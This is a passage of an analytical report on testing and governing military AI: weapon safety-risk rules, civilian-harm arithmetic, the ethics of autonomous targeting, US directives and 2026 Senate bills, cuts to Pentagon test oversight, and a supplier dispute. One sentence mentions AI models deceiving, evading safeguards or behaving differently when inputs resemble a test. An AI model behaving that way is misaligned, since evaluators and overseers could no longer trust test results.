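The user representative speaks for the forces that will operate the drone, but nobody in the procedure represents the family in the van. These officials also do not approve particular attacks; the commander has to judge each one.

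### When is more safety too expensive?

British engineers must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 105 Safety Risk Management* (2026) lets them stop only when the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Cost includes money, time and lost military capability.

Suppose a thermal camera would prevent six wrongful deaths over the life of a drone fleet and cost £20 million. If officials value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £12 million, and the camera would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, officials must still buy it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If they set that limit at three times the benefit, or £36 million, the camera falls within it. But the camera's weight might shorten the drone's range so much that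 the drone can no longer reach the enemy's artillery. The soldiers whom that artillery kills would then count against the camera, and no trial on a test range can measure how many there will be.

The Ministry of Defence's *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* (2022) allows officials of suitable rank to expose personnel to dangers that civilian employers could not, if an essential capability requires it, but a tight project budget does not justify doing so. Tolerating a risk differs from ignoring it, in the Ministry's view, because people who tolerate a risk keep it under review and go on trying to reduce it.

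The Ministry's example categories treat a single death as "catastrophic" if the victim had nothing to do with the munition. Among people who work with the munition, the term means several deaths. Officials may also consider whether people run a risk as part of their duty or have it imposed on them. The code covers the inherent safety of munitions, such as a shell that explodes in storage, not the choice of targets. If armies applied the same reasoning to targeting, they would treat a risk to the family in the van as more serious than the same risk to the drone's crew.

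### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

Refusing a weapon has risks too, because soldiers will probably do the job some other way. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that refusing could lead to more civilian deaths. He hypothesizes that machines could one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, because a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and has no fear, anger or wish for revenge. He cites a 2006 US military survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten troops admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

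Arkin's proposal is narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Counterpoint*, he would limit autonomous weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone, and to intense wars between states. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he writes that he is not averse to a ban but considers one premature.

American diplomats have made a similar case at UN talks on autonomous weapons. Their statement *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) lists five ways to protect civilians: munitions that disarm themselves, better awareness of civilians nearby, better estimates of an attack's effects, more precise automatic targeting, and less need to fire immediately in self-defence. In another statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the diplomats argued that taking such opportunities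 can be as important as minimising risks. The five ideas need very different evidence, because a shell can disarm itself after an hour without recognising anybody, while automatic targeting depends on telling a van from a military truck.

Comparing a weapon with its alternatives is sensible, and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends that testers do it in each setting where an army might use the weapon. But the comparison requires the soldiers' error rate, and no reliable figure seems to exist. Armies investigate some wrongful attacks, but they rarely count the occasions on which a soldier correctly held fire. The Pentagon's comparison of Maven with human analysts covers labelling images, not deciding whether to shoot.

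An army could try to measure both rates in trials. If soldiers wrongly fired at 4 per cent of the civilians they met and the drone at 2 per cent, testers would need about 1,140 independent trials of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Those trials would not test the main reason for Arkin's hope, because soldiers on a test range are not terrified or grieving for a friend. The trials would probably also understate the drone's errors unless someone worked hard to deceive it.

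Even a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. The expected number of civilians killed by mistake is

attacks × share that are wrong × deaths per wrong attack.

The figures below are hypothetical. In every case the AI makes mistakes half as often as the soldiers.

| Who selects the targets | Attacks | Share wrong | Deaths per wrong attack | Civilians killed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
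| Soldiers | 1,000 | 2% | 3 | 60 |
| AI, with as many attacks | 1,000 | 1% | 3 | 30 |
| AI, with three times as many attacks | 3,000 | 1% | 3 | 90 |
| AI, with deadlier mistakes | 1,000 | 1% | 8 | 80 |

If AI doubles the pace of attacks, the error rate has to halve to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. But faster attacks may shorten a war, and precise ones may replace shelling that would have killed more people. A fair comparison would therefore cover whole campaigns, which is far harder than comparing single attacks.

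A drone's errors may also fall on different people than soldiers' errors do. Soldiers' mistakes have many causes and many kinds of victim, whereas a drone's might all involve drivers of one model of van. The total number of mistakes could fall while those drivers are in more danger than before. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and distinguished two ways a society can weigh harm. It can add up all the harm, or it can give extra weight to harm concentrated on one person, so that disabling someone for a year counts as worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. By the second standard, the drone's lower total might not be an improvement. Civilians can also learn to slow down and show their hands at a checkpoint, but they have no way to learn what makes a drone mistake them for a target.

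### Can anyone accept a risk on behalf of foreign civilians?

Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and let others decide how much of it society will bear. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, likewise want democratic societies to consider which dangers of military AI they will accept. This would make governments answerable to their own voters, but not to the people under the drone, who usually live in another country and cannot vote in the one that sent it.

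Defenders of AI weapons can reply that civilians never agreed to artillery either, and that the law of armed conflict permits some harm to them without their consent. If a drone halved the danger to civilians, they would have good reason to prefer it. That is a serious reply when the attack would happen anyway. But a cheap drone may make possible an attack that no commander would have risked a pilot for, and without the drone those civilians would not have been attacked at all. Civilians also have to rely on the attacker's figures for how much the drone reduces the danger.

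### Could responsibility fall on nobody?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought nobody could be when a weapon learns and chooses its own targets. The programmers cannot fully predict its choices and may have warned the army about this. The commander did not choose the target. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, though he had in mind machines more independent than today's drones.

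The United States answers that the commander is using a tool. Its *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the central task as making sure that machines do what commanders and operators intend. A later US paper (2019) adds that the technology could make suspected violations easier to investigate.

This works well when a commander picks out a particular truck. But *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also covers weapons that select targets the commander did not know about when activating them. A commander who sends the drone to attack military trucks on a certain road has not chosen the van it hits. Somebody is to blame if the commander ignored the drone's known limits, or if an official approved it on evidence he knew was false. But if everyone was careful and this was the one failure in 1,000, there may be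 nobody to blame.

The same is true of a shell with a hidden flaw, and few people conclude that using shells is immoral. A government can still admit what happened and compensate the family. Sparrow's objection has more force when investigators cannot explain a failure, because they cannot tell bad luck from carelessness. Good records would help, but few are left when a drone destroys itself.

Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either, as the aftermath of the Minab school strike shows.

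### Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that a soldier has to understand people's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this. This prediction might prove wrong as machines improve. The organisation also appeals to the Martens Clause, a principle of international law that refers to the "dictates of public conscience". That objection does not depend on the machines' ability, because the public might find killing by machine abhorrent however accurate it became.

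Sparrow tried to explain that reaction in a later article, *Robots and Respect*. He conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but argued that such targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. His argument is strongest if the robot itself is the killer. If the robot is only the soldiers' tool, whether using it shows disrespect depends on convention, much as customs decide what counts as an insult to the dead. *Crimes of Dispassion* disputes the hope that killing without emotion will be more ethical. It describes autonomous weapons as part of a longer history of systematic killing that degrades both the victims and their killers.

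One reply to the dignity objection is that mines and long-range missiles already kill people whom nobody has looked at, and that a soldier who does look may feel only contempt. If machines made fewer mistakes, some civilians would die because of a rule that only people may decide to kill. Someone who holds the dignity view can accept that consequence. Many people similarly oppose torture even where it might save lives. The disagreement depends largely on whether the commander decides to kill by launching the drone or the drone decides later, and accuracy tests cannot answer that question. The objection applies less directly to software that only recommends targets, although an officer who approves each target in 20 seconds also gives the victim little thought.

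### What if waiting is more dangerous?

In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth also told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

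Delaying a system for more tests can kill people. Suppose an interceptor drone would save three people a week by shooting down incoming missiles, and further tests would take ten weeks. Then 30 people would die during the wait. If the tests have a 10 per cent chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people, they save 20 lives on average, so the army should field the interceptor now. If the chance is 20 per cent, they save 40, and the army should wait.

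Who may accept the remaining risk depends on the system, which makes it hard to generalize about military AI. An interceptor used over the sea endangers few civilians, while software that ranks targets in a city endangers many. Who is harmed also depends on the choice between waiting and acting. A country that waits may lose its own soldiers, and one that acts too soon may kill another country's civilians. Haste can also kill allies, as it did when Patriot crews who had trained to fire early killed allied airmen.

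Kritski and Almeida draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wanted people to let the dangers they foresee guide their use of technology. That advice does not automatically favour caution, since a government can also foresee losing a war.

Hegseth's claim would gain support if units that received AI early lost fewer people than similar units without it, while failures in monitored use stayed rare. There is already some evidence for it in Ukraine, where both sides change their weapons quickly. The claim would lose support if serious faults emerged that a few more weeks of testing would have caught, or if most delays proved to have nothing to do with testing. Hegseth's own list of obstacles includes contracting, hiring and data sharing, which the Pentagon could speed up without giving up any evidence about safety.

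Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the memo for measuring success by the speed of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But the memo does not require a count of failures or of civilians harmed. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten AI projects in which three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without that monitoring, the Pentagon will have little evidence to check whether Hegseth was right.

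## What do national rules add to testing, and are they kept?

Testers can estimate how often a drone mistakes a civilian van for a military truck. Governments also need rules, and people with the time and authority to enforce them, because testing cannot stop a commander from sending the drone into a crowded town or make anyone monitor it afterwards or withdraw it when it fails.

### What a rule can do that a test cannot

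The simplest rule forbids a use. A government may ban autonomous attacks near hospitals because no trial can show that the risk is low enough, or because it considers such attacks wrong however accurate the drone is. A narrower rule limits time and place. If the trials covered only open country by day, an order to use the drone only in those conditions makes the testers' limits binding on a commander.

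Rules can also give people duties. An independent reviewer can reject weak evidence that a programme's own staff, under pressure to deliver, might accept. If an army names the accountable commander before an attack, it is harder for everyone to blame the software afterwards. A duty to report failures helps an army notice when a fault that seemed rare in trials is common in war. Someone also needs the power to stop the army from fielding a weapon, because finding a fault in a test protects nobody if the army uses the weapon anyway.

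Rules also have weaknesses. An official who has to sign a form may sign it without reading the evidence. Most rules need exceptions for emergencies, and in a long war officials can come to see almost any situation as an emergency.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to make sure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level varies with the weapon. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before an attack, by choosing the road, the time and the type of target.

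Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and the test plans. Before fielding, a similar group checks the results. The tests must be realistic and account for what an enemy might do. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. It needs a new review if engineers later substantially change its algorithms, or if the army wants to use it against different targets or in different surroundings.

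Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack while an operator supervises. The defensive weapons are exempt because nobody can ask for instructions about every incoming missile. But an air-defence system such as the Patriot would probably be exempt too, and Patriot crews killed three allied airmen in 2003.

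The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The legal review is still compulsory.

The 2023 edition appears to remain in force in December 2026. Two Senate bills introduced in June 2026 take many of their definitions and exemptions from the directive. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which described the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI in October, names the January 2026 AI strategy as the latest document. The directive is not very secure, because the Pentagon can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress.

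### Why the directive leaves out software that gives advice

The directive applies to what a weapon does after someone activates it. A program that ranks buildings on a screen is not a weapon system because it fires nothing, and the analyst who picks a building from the list selects the target. The directive is meant to prevent failures in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend. A person who approves a bad recommendation does intend the attack, at least in the narrow sense that they chose that building.

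This distinction made more sense when such software only sorted images than it does when a system proposes hundreds of targets a day and reviewers have little time to check each one. Other rules still apply to decision-support systems, including the law of armed conflict, ordinary targeting procedures and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. But the directive does not require the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons to confirm that a system like Maven has passed realistic tests. Maven therefore did not have to go through that review, whatever part it played in the strike on the school at Minab.

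One reason to keep the directive narrow is that almost every modern headquarters uses software that affects the choice of targets, from maps to databases. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to approve all of it, they would have little time left to review weapons that fire by themselves. A broader rule would have to distinguish programs that recommend people or buildings for attack from programs that only display them.

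### Legal reviews and British approvals

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty. The United States is not, but it has conducted its own legal reviews since the 1970s.

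The reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. The last question is the hardest for the truck-hunting drone, because the answer depends on how often the drone attacks vans, in which surroundings and with which safeguards. The reviewers therefore need test results as well as the design, and any limits of the tests also limit the review. But if the drone did well in open country and badly in towns, the reviewers can limit their approval to open country.

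Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Only a minority of the treaty's parties are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. The treaty predates software that changes every few months and does not specify when a retrained drone becomes a new weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare". A review covers the weapon in general, not its use in a particular attack.

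The British directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI across defence, including software that only gives advice, so it does not have the gap in Directive 3000.09. Each of the main organisations within the Ministry of Defence has a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams assess the risks, and higher risks require approval from more senior people, with ministers involved in the most serious cases.

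This arrangement sends dangerous projects to senior people without sending them minor ones too. But if a team underrates the risk of its own project in the first assessment, someone less senior approves it. American teams have the same incentive to rate a hazard "remote" instead of "occasional". JSP 936 is policy rather than law, so the Ministry can change it. Outsiders also cannot compare the approvals with the evidence behind them, because the Ministry does not routinely publish either.

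### The HALO Act and the gaps in testing

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer change those parts alone. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

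A drone or other unmanned weapon that loses its radio link may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected. The 2012 directive applied a similar rule only to semi-autonomous weapons. If jamming cuts the link while a drone is flying towards a column of trucks that its operator selected, the drone may still attack that column but may not look for another.

The wording is less clear about a drone that searches for a whole class of targets. The clause refers to "specific types of targets" as well as individual ones. If an operator selects "military trucks" before launch, the Pentagon could argue that the drone may keep choosing individual trucks after losing its link, with the usual risk that it mistakes a van for one. It is also unclear whether a drone that never had a link, like those in the Zaporizhzhia attack, counts as having lost one.

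**Continuous monitoring.** The defense secretary would have to set up procedures for detecting when a change in the software or the surroundings calls for new tests or a new legal review. This addresses distribution shift, such as families beginning to use a road that carried only military trucks during the trials. The duty applies only "to the greatest extent possible", which could allow the use of a drone that sends back no data.

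The Pentagon's independent test office would also keep a central register of failures and unintended behaviour. If three units each saw a drone attack the same model of van once, an analyst who read all three reports would have reason to suspect a pattern that each unit would probably miss on its own.

Each system would keep records of the data used to select each target, the system's decision logic and its operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. After the Minab strike, such records might have shown what part AI played. The system would also have to show its operators the quality of the data it relied on, which might help a reviewer notice a ten-year-old label.

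The bill would make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much AI contributed to it. This partly answers Robert Sparrow's worry that nobody would be responsible for what a learning weapon does. But the bill gives the role to the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, who may be a general with many other duties. Such a general cannot examine each target and might reasonably object to being blamed for an error nobody could have foreseen.

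Before a system could be fielded, three senior officials would jointly have to verify that it had been tested in realistic conditions, including against enemy interference. They would have to repeat this if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures changed materially. This would prevent a programme from relying on evidence about an old version, but it could be slow, depending largely on which updates the officials treated as material. If engineers updated a drone every three months and each update needed a two-month review, every version would be approved for only a month before its replacement was ready.

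The bill would require testing for every programme, whichever purchasing route it used and whether or not the independent test office was overseeing it. Trials would have to include adaptive opponents and realistic civilian activity. Testers "may" also check whether operators have enough time to think and can reject a recommendation, but they would not have to. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this check should be compulsory.

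**Stopping use.** The secretary would have 180 days after the law took effect to review the systems already in service, and would have to "immediately cease all use" of any he could not certify as meeting the law's main requirements. Under the same clause, he would also give any justification for continuing to use such a system during repairs. The two provisions are in tension, and a future secretary could use the second to weaken the first.

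The bill's exemptions matter as much as its duties. Weapons that defend bases and ships would need the senior review only if their engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure. The directive already exempts these weapons, and the bill adds this condition. Software whose only purpose is to identify potential targets would be exempt from most of the bill, though apparently not from its testing requirements. Systems that are not weapon systems would also be exempt. A separate program that recommends buildings as targets to an analyst might therefore remain outside the law, although the bill's main definition mentions AI that recommends targets.

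Another exemption covers defences that must react too quickly for a person to approve each shot, as long as they are not likely to hurt anyone. The list of exempt systems ends with "unmanned aircraft systems", which a hurried reader could take to mean drones rather than defences against drones.

The bill does not set a failure rate. Officials would have to find that a system's results were "sufficiently accurate" and that its designers had minimised failures. A single rate could hardly suit both a missile interceptor and a drone that targets trucks, but without one, two secretaries could reach opposite decisions from the same trials.

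### A stricter bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, six days before the HALO Act. It explicitly covers decision-support systems, and would classify AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" application. An official at or above the level of under secretary would have to approve each such application in writing. Before that, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, document its known limitations and prepare a fallback for failures.

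The accountable person would need training, access to the reasons for important recommendations and the "practical ability" to stop the system. A signature does not guarantee that ability, because an officer may have the legal authority to pause a targeting system but no realistic chance of doing so while a superior waits for targets.

The bill would also require companies that provide leading AI models to report tampering with training data within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour, such as deception or evasion of safeguards. These reports would give the Pentagon information that its own tests may miss, especially if a model behaves differently when its inputs resemble a test. They would not cover behaviour that the company has also missed.

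S. 4656 would reverse the usual presumption about autonomous weapons by barring the Pentagon from developing, buying or using one unless it fell under an exception, such as defending a base or intercepting surface-to-air missiles. For any other autonomous weapon, including the truck-hunting drone, the secretary would have to ask Congress for permission, and both houses would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. The secretary would also have to explain in the request how the safeguards would prevent "flash wars" and unintended escalation. Permission would expire after three years.

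| | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that select their own targets | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review | Banned, with exceptions |
| Software that only recommends targets | Not covered | Probably exempt from most duties | Covered |
| Defence of bases and ships | Exempt from senior review | Exempt, except near many civilians or vital infrastructure | Allowed if the secretary certifies it |
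| What Congress learns | Depends on separate laws | Reports twice a year | Notice before first use, with delays allowed in emergencies |
| Way round the main restriction | Waiver for urgent need | No general waiver | Permission from Congress for a named system |

The two bills have different weaknesses. A secretary determined to move fast could satisfy much of the HALO Act by interpreting words such as "material" and "sufficient" loosely. S. 4656 leaves less room for interpretation, but its ban might deprive American forces of a useful weapon while Congress was occupied with other matters. Special procedures would speed up the vote but could not guarantee that a majority would approve.

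### What Congress has already enacted

The laws in force are more modest. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The act for 2026 also requires notice of waivers. These provisions let lawmakers learn that the Pentagon has changed or waived a rule, but do not stop it from doing so.

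Section 904 of the 2026 act requires the secretary to request enough money for the independent test office to carry out its duties. In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Warren and other members of the House and Senate armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had also directed the office to report on the effects of its reorganisation within 60 days of a spending law, but the office had not submitted the report by May.

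### Do AI projects follow the Pentagon's own guidance?

The Pentagon does not routinely publish its decisions under Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons have passed or failed the senior review. More is known about its wider guidance on "responsible AI", which applies to advisory software as well as weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

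GAO asked officials about ten projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to NPR, most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Identifying risks may be a sign of good practice, so six is not necessarily worse than a lower number. The four unaligned projects are a clearer concern because testers usually measure a system against its requirements. A system with no monitoring can pass every test if its requirements don't include monitoring.

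The survey covered only ten projects, while the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO took its examples from selected parts of the department. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system. Even if the ten projects had been a random sample, the share of all projects with this problem could be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the ten were also at an early stage. The survey shows that the guidance does not reach every project, but it cannot show how common the problem is.

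One reason may be that the tenets are not binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. There are also few staff to help projects follow the tenets. The Responsible AI Division was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled as of February 2026, and GAO expected the Pentagon to leave the others vacant. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage and to define the duties of the forum in which officials discuss responsible AI, but it had done neither by 22 October.

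The office in charge of AI has also lost rank. The chief digital and AI officer reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, and now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The change could bring the office closer to the engineers who build AI, but it also puts the official who oversees responsible AI under one of the officials who want AI fielded quickly.

The meaning of "responsible AI" has changed. The 2022 plan presented trustworthy systems as the way to adopt AI faster. GAO explains that under the January 2026 strategy, responsible AI also means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A project could meet that part of the definition without additional testing.

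### How much can the independent test office still oversee?

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and a failed anti-aircraft gun. The office approves plans for realistic tests of major weapons and reports on the results. Because it is separate from the programmes that develop the weapons, it can tell Congress that a weapon does not work even when the service that wants it disagrees.

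In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number had risen to 45 by September, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The list of programmes it oversaw also shrank, from 265 to 173. Some had completed their tests, the Pentagon had cancelled some, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from about 2.1 to 3.8.

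The loss was greater than the staff numbers alone suggest, because remaining staff told GAO that they had inherited programmes outside their expertise. The end of a support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, although the office created new units for cyber and space. Senior civilian deputies, whose standing was comparable to that of a two-star general, lost their posts, and less senior testers may find it harder to tell senior officers that a trial was too easy.

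The office has the least oversight of programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets a service skip some of the usual steps to prototype or field a weapon quickly. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Some of the office's staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid tests that the law requires for other weapons.

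That figure shows that most fast-track programmes lack this particular independent check. The other 95 may still have been tested by the services' own test organisations. The figure covers all kinds of weapons, and Defense News gives no separate number for AI. GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a serious fault because of the cuts. The law does not clearly require the independent check. GAO asked Congress to consider whether it should, and the HALO Act's clause on testing for every purchasing route is one possible response.

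The results have also become harder for outsiders to judge. By 31 July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Warren's office points out that these reports contained no secrets and had let the public see which weapons had serious defects. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defends the staff cuts as a way to save money. Hegseth's original memo projected savings of $300 million a year, and the lawmakers asked for the analysis behind that figure.

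If one bad weapon reached the troops because of weaker oversight, repairs could easily cost more than $300 million. But nobody has shown how many bad weapons the office stopped each year before the cuts. An estimate would have to compare the faults its staff found with those the services would have found on their own.

### The Pentagon's case for removing delay

The Pentagon has good reasons to complain about slowness. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, two years longer than a similar group in 2019. An enemy's jammers, cameras and tactics would change many times in 12 years, so delay can make test results obsolete before a weapon enters service.

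In November 2025 Hegseth said that the Pentagon would deliberately take on more "acquisition risk" so that troops would face less "operational risk". In other words, he accepts more failed purchases in exchange for getting useful weapons to troops sooner. A memo that month directed the department to reduce test oversight and simplify test requirements, while also modernising its test facilities.

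The most persuasive example is defence against drones, where soldiers can die because of delays. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to speed up the approval of weapons that bring down drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told DefenseScoop that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth has also put a single manager in charge of buying unmanned systems and defences against them (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). One manager may decide faster than several committees, but someone whose job is to deliver weapons cannot also review them independently.

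The January 2026 AI strategy extends this approach to software. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. It also set a deadline of 30 days after release for adopting leading AI models. Kane and Chaudhry consider the removal of many old barriers long overdue, but they criticise the strategy for not also building enough capacity at the Pentagon to evaluate what it adopts.

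The board can waive test requirements that are not set by statute, so it matters whether a rule is a law or a directive. On its face, that power could cover the requirements in Directive 3000.09, which is policy, though Kane and Chaudhry do not report any case in which the board has used it that way. The testing duties in the HALO Act would be statutory, so the board could not waive them.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, confirmed the emphasis on speed and repeated the demand to deploy new models within about a month. Assurance is one of its four pillars, and it calls for military AI to follow applicable laws and policies. But it does not assign the assurance work to a particular office, so an official who misses the deadline will be easier to identify than one who neglects the tests.

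GAO compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it reveals problems that already exist. Programmes often begin with unrealistic promises, and tests late in development reveal the trouble. The delay then looks like a testing problem, although the fault was there years earlier. Cancelling the test would shorten the schedule but leave the fault in the weapon.

GAO's alternative is to involve testers from the start, try small versions early and use feedback from troops. It made 13 recommendations along these lines in December 2025, and the Pentagon agreed fully or partly with 12. According to Warren's office, neither the department nor the services had carried out any of them by August 2026. The main weakness in the Pentagon's case is that it quickly removed people who check weapons but has been slow to make changes that might have sped up the checking.

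Evidence could still prove Hegseth right. If fast-track weapons reached troops years earlier with as few serious defects as weapons that went through full oversight, much of the old system would look wasteful. A fair comparison would need someone to record defects in both groups the same way, which is one of the test office's jobs.

### Can a supplier set the rules?

AI companies attach conditions to the use of their models, and in 2026 Anthropic's conditions led to a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

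Each side has a serious argument. A developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a company can normally refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers dangerous. The government can reply that elected leaders and the law, not a private company, should decide how a country defends itself. The government also cannot plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through.

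In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

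These cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons are safe or whether Anthropic's limits were wise. A supplier's conditions have little force when the customer can go elsewhere, and on 1 May the Pentagon cleared seven more companies to provide models for its most secret networks. A group of suppliers with the same conditions would have more influence, but critics might then object that a few companies were making defence policy together.

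Company rules also change when managers, contracts or owners change, and citizens cannot vote on them. Congress could set limits that apply to the Pentagon whichever model it buys. S. 4656 would limit both disputed uses by barring most autonomous weapons and restricting the use of AI to track or profile people in the United States.

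## What could international agreements add, and what has been agreed?

An act of Congress binds only the United States. Even if S. 4656 took effect and American forces needed permission for most autonomous weapons, Russia could keep attacking Ukrainian cities with drones that choose their own targets. A government may also worry that a rival will exploit its restraint. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a prisoner's dilemma at a summit on military AI in February 2026.

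In the earlier example of two rival states, Blue and Red, each gains 1 point by cutting its tests, whatever the other does. If only Blue passes a law requiring full tests, Red cuts its tests and Blue scores −3, the worst result in the example. An agreement could change Red's choice by penalising breaches. Suppose a state that breaks the agreement has a chance q of being caught, and then loses P points in trade or trust. Cutting tests leaves that state worse off on average once q × P exceeds the 1 point it gains. The penalty has to exceed 2 points if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and 20 points if it is 5 per cent, so the value of an agreement depends heavily on whether anyone can check compliance.

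An agreement can also give states a shared definition of terms such as "adequately tested." Without one, Blue might apply the term to its drones after 3,000 trials and Red after 30. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

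### The two-part proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, has recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. The rules would ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. They would restrict the rest by limiting what they may attack, for how long, over what area and how many times, and by requiring people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. Many governments support a treaty that combines bans and restrictions in this way. Talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons.

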